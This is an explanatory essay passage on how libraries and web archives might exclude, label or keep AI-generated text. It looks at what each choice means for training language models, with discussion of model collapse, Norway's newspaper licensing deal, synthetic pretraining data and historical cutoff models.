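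Each label also needs a date and a stated basis, like the local notes suggested earlier for suspected books. A historian will learn far more from "Labelled by Facebook, seen 4 July 2026" than from "AI-generated". A cataloguer who flagged an essay in April 2024 because it contained "delve" may have been right, but a later reader can weigh that judgement only if the record includes the reason. When staff correct a label, they should keep the old one with its date. Historians could then see which books librarians suspected in the 2020s and on what evidence.

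## What do these choices mean for AI models trained on archived records?

A model adjusts slightly to every page in its training corpus, the text or media it learns from. A historian can set aside a doubtful page after reading it, but developers can't reliably undo one page's effect on a model. They therefore have to filter the corpus before training, using whatever someone recorded about each item or whatever a program can detect.

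### How archived text reaches a model

Much of the text that language models learn from comes through Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose copies of the web Visokay and colleagues sampled. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard approach to GPT-3. OpenAI trained that model on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from raw material that included 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data. Well-documented models from 2025 were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens.

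Before training a model on a web crawl, developers typically strip out menus and code, sort pages by language, drop those that look like spam or gibberish, and remove duplicates. These steps mostly catch bad writing, so a fluent AI-generated article will usually get through.

Digitised library books are a smaller but better documented source. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, digitised in a project with Google that began in 2006. They contain 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of even a 14-trillion-token training set. The books have no known copyright, but the terms on the Institutional Data Initiative's download page allow only noncommercial use and forbid users to pass the data on, so a company that wants to train a model on the books has to ask first.

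Common Corpus is about eight times larger, at roughly 2 trillion tokens, and has much looser terms. Langlais and colleagues used only material that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including about 2 million books from the Internet Archive, government documents, scientific papers and computer code.

National libraries also hold much recent text, most of it still in copyright. France's national audiovisual institute (INA) and national library (BnF) summarise their legal guide in *Synthèse du guide juridique sur l'utilisation des données patrimoniales* (2026). The summary counts legal deposit copies as heritage data and warns that using protected items requires the rightsholders' permission, apart from narrow exceptions that include text and data mining. So a publisher's duty to deposit a book with the BnF doesn't automatically allow an AI company to train on it.

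### Norway's newspapers

Norway negotiated that permission for its newspapers. Publishers' organisations complained to the government in late 2023 about the use of their work in training, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence to guide a compensation scheme. The library and two university groups compared models trained with and without protected newspapers and books. The Norwegian health directorate's page *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* reports that the models trained with the protected material were better.

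The National Library signed a deal with the rights organisation Kopinor in December 2025. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), rightsholders receive 45 million kroner a year. According to Kopinor's website, the deal covers newspaper text more than a year old. It excludes pictures, magazines and the specialist press. The library can share the finished models but not the training corpus.

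In May 2026, the National Library of Norway (2026) released a family of models called Borealis. The full versions, unlike the open ones, were trained on about 10,000 newspaper-based exercises in writing headlines and introductions. By August the library was also using newspaper text in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). One model's further training used about 90 billion tokens, according to the hosting company Featherless' page *nb-gpt-gemma4-26b-a4b-instruct-aurora-2604-pre* (2026). These tokens came from the library's Aurora dataset, which mixes licensed material with other sources.

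The agreement has no clause on articles written with AI, and publishers supply their newspapers "as is". The National Library of Norway (2026) describes the one-year limit as a "rolling cutoff date", so articles from 2023 and 2024 already qualify. Every three months, publishers can list articles for removal for any reason they consider relevant. They could use the list to withdraw AI-written articles, but they have no duty to identify such articles.

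Removal affects only future training. If either side ends the agreement, models the library has already trained and shared stay in circulation, which supports the archivists' view of training as a disposition decision. The library also has little control over any training done before it started work on a model. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, for example, started from Google's Gemma 4, and the agreement explicitly leaves the earlier training of such models outside its scope.

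### How a model loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with formalising the idea in work first released in 2023 and now usually cited in its 2024 version.

A simple calculation shows the mechanism. Draw 100 numbers from a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a variance of 1. Fit a new normal curve to them by calculating their mean and variance, then throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve and fit again. A sample's own mean lies closer to its numbers than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average. For samples of size n:

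expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99^100) remains after 100 rounds.

That average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because the variance happens to grow in a few runs. The median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes the bias, so the average stays at 1. But the median run still falls to about 36%, because the random errors multiply from round to round.

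Rare cases disappear first. On the original curve, 4.6% of numbers lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. On a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance, only about 0.1% lie that far out. In a text archive, the rare cases might be dialect words, small villages and unpopular opinions.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment on medical text in which each new model learned only from the previous one's output. The vocabulary fell from 3,611 words to 62. Mixing in real data stabilised the results, and higher proportions of it helped more.

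### What changes if the original data stay

The assumption that all the original data is thrown away is a very strong one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the real data, added each model's output to it, and found that the error stayed below a fixed limit however many rounds of training followed.

The same is true of the normal curve. If every batch of 100 numbers stays in the pool, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, so the expected variance shrinks by only 1/(100 × j²) in round j. Those losses total less than 2%, even over infinitely many rounds.

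| Rounds | Variance left if each batch replaces the last | Variance left if every batch stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 98.4% |

The live web falls somewhere between the two columns. Adding an AI-generated page doesn't delete an older one written by a person, but old pages disappear when their owners stop paying for hosting. An archive that keeps those pages makes the right-hand column more realistic.

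Synthetic data can still harm models that avoid collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data in this way can't make models better over successive rounds. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small share of synthetic data does lasting damage as the training set becomes very large. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, puts that share as low as 0.1%.

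This result is compatible with *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a fundamental difference, because the two concern different kinds of failure. Even when real data stops errors from growing without limit, a small synthetic share can still prevent a model from becoming as good as one trained on clean data.

Suppose human sentences average 20 words, AI sentences average 15, and AI wrote a tenth of the sentences in an archive. The archive's average is then 19.5 words. Someone who estimates the human average from a sample of 100 sentences will hardly notice the half-word error, because chance errors are larger. With 100 million sentences, chance errors almost vanish, but the estimate is still half a word too low, and collecting more of the same mixture won't correct it.

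It is uncertain how much this matters for large language models. Kang and colleagues point out that the theory behind strong collapse uses simplified models, such as regression, and that the language experiments were small.

### Synthetic text that developers want

Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. In a study from Meta, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of AI text: web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

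With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Training on rewritten text alone had no such advantage, and training on textbooks alone did notably worse than training on web pages. Text rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text rewritten by one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse.

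The results for textbook mixtures are less clear than Kang and colleagues suggest in their summary, which describes them as showing the patterns that model collapse predicts. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat ordinary web text once the training set passed about 20 billion tokens, although a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did worse.

These results don't mean that a web archive with 30% AI text is a good training set. Each rewritten page was based on an existing web page, and the developers knew which pages they had rewritten and could choose how much of the training data those pages made up. A content farm's articles may not be based on existing pages, and nobody knows how many there are. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training, so their study can't show what happens when later models are trained on these models' output.

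Other developers have tried rewriting web pages as tutorials and other structured text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), they checked whether the rewriting put answers to the tests used to judge models into the generated text. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million generated documents (0.057%) shared a run of ten words with a test item. A developer can run such checks on its own synthetic text but can't find out how a stranger made an archived page.

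Filtering synthetic text also helps. In the medical experiments, removing poor-quality synthetic images gave better results than mixing them in unfiltered, even when only 25% of the data were real. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives theoretical support, describing one way synthetic data can limit a model's progress and the conditions under which it helps.

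### What an archive can add

An archive's most distinctive contribution is human text that developers can't get from today's web. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, overlapped with Common Corpus. Closed newspapers and defunct personal sites would add more, where the law allows it.

Capture dates are nearly as useful. A page that a crawler saved in 2019 can't contain ChatGPT's writing, so developers can select it without running an AI-text detector.

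Labels matter because most proposed remedies for model collapse depend on them in some way. *SynthSentry* (2026) says these remedies assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows which model made the text, or has labels. An unlabelled archive offers none of these. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) models this situation mathematically, assuming that nobody can be certain where an individual example came from and that each round adds output from the latest model.

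Without labels, a developer can use a detector to filter out AI-generated text. In the web archive from the "sense of community" example, dropping everything the detector flags would cut the AI share from 25% to about 6% and lose 2% of the human text. But detectors can wrongly flag human text far more often on pages that mix English with another language, so the filter could remove much of what bilingual communities wrote.

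Harvard's dataset is a good example of how to label data. Its field names end in `_src` if the information came from the collection, `_gen` if the project's analysis generated it, and `_ext` if it came from outside. A library could similarly put a publisher's statement about AI in one field and a detector's score in another. Developers could then trust the statement and ignore the score, or set their own threshold for the score.

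### Is text from before 2022 clean?

Pre-2022 text contains much less machine-generated material than today's web, but it does contain some. Visokay and colleagues estimate that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 contained AI text, depending on how well connected the site was. Some of that may be residual detector error. Langlais and colleagues also cite a 2021 study when discussing machine-generated text in web data. Translation software and template-filling programs were producing web pages long before chatbots.

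Wrong dates are a bigger problem for books and journals. Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable date for only 68% of the volumes in Harvard's collection. They treated periodicals as undated because the date fields tend to cover the publication's whole run. A developer who relied on the first year in those fields could admit a 2025 issue of a journal founded in 1990.

That mistake has already happened with an earlier cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained mostly on Harvard's books and meant to contain no information from after 1913. It still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to later volumes of serials that had started before the cutoff.

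A recent transcription of an old book can also contain new text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) found that AI transcription tools tend to insert modern facts into historical documents. Langlais and colleagues corrected errors in scanned text with an AI tool, which they acknowledge can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool" on badly damaged pages. They also replaced personal details with fictitious but realistic ones. A newspaper printed in 1890 and corrected by AI in 2024 is therefore not purely pre-2022 text, and a library should record both dates.

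Refusing AI transcription can also harm training if archives rely on conventional scanning software instead. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on that software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. As with restored photographs, it is safest to keep the originals (the page image and the first transcription) alongside the corrected version.

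### The cost of stopping the clock

A model trained on a corpus that ends in 2021 will lack later events and will probably do worse on text written after that year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish from before 1918, cites 2021 research that found this drop in performance and found that making the model larger didn't solve it. It also cites a 2022 study in which further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

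A model's knowledge also thins out before its cutoff, because people go on writing about a year long after it ends. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows this with a classical Chinese model whose corpus stops in 1840. Its developers measured how well the model predicted each year's entries in annals compiled after the cutoff, and the predictions began to worsen before 1840. The court chronicles that dominate the corpus for that dynasty end in 1820, and scholars compiled the next reign's chronicles only in 1856, after the cutoff.

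A web corpus that ends in 2021 would likewise contain the first news reports about the COVID-19 pandemic but few of the later studies and none of the official inquiries that reported in 2023. Using a cutoff date to exclude AI text would therefore also exclude human corrections to what people wrote in 2020.

### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers deliberately train models only on text written before a chosen date. An ordinary model has been trained on accounts of the First World War, so hindsight can affect its answer when someone asks what people in 1913 expected to happen. A model trained only on text from before the war avoids this problem if its developers have dated the text correctly.

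TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Levine and colleagues' model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Another group's Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

These models are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, while GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 48.8%. Luo and colleagues removed questions about modern life and had an AI model rewrite the rest in nineteenth-century prose. On this revised test, TypewriterLM scored 40.0% and GPT-2 XL scored 41.2%. Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from the test's language, though the rewriting may also have changed how hard the questions were.

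For a more direct comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing. On average, talkie did worse, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

Both comparisons probably exaggerate the harm a 2021 cutoff would do, because the historical corpora are also small and full of scanning errors. Text from 2021 is plentiful, mostly digital from the start, and much closer to today's English.

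Even careful developers find it hard to keep modern influence out of historical models. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War. Part of the influence comes from later training. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model to judge talkie's answers, and one version started writing answers like internet list articles. Luo and colleagues took every answer in their instruction data from pre-1913 texts, with strict limits on vocabulary, but still used a modern model to write some of the instructions.

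### Excluding, labelling or keeping everything

None of these studies trained models on one archive under all three policies, so any comparison has to combine separate experiments with some inference.

| Archive's policy | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude suspected AI text | Real data reduces collapse in repeated training; detectors also flag some human pages | That exclusion from an archive would noticeably improve a large model |
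| Keep and label it | Known synthetic text can help or harm, depending on its type and share | That archives' labels would be accurate and complete enough to give developers the same control |
| Keep it unlabelled | Keeping the original data limits the growth of errors, mainly in simplified models | How much harm the AI text does to a large model trained once on the mixture |

Labelling seems the best policy for training as well as for history. Developers with a labelled archive can exclude all the AI text, keep a small part of it, or use it to train a better detector. An archive that excludes AI text makes that choice for every developer. Keeping everything unlabelled preserves the human text, but each developer then has to detect the AI text separately.

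An archive's policy will have little effect on the largest English-language models, whose developers can crawl the web themselves. A library that deletes generated pages from its own collection doesn't remove them from Common Crawl. Archive policy matters far more in a small language such as Norwegian, where the National Library is a main supplier of good text. The library's agreement with Kopinor provides for regular meetings to discuss whether developments in AI call for changes. At one of these meetings, the library could ask publishers to mark articles written by AI while the journalists who know which ones they are still work at the newspaper.
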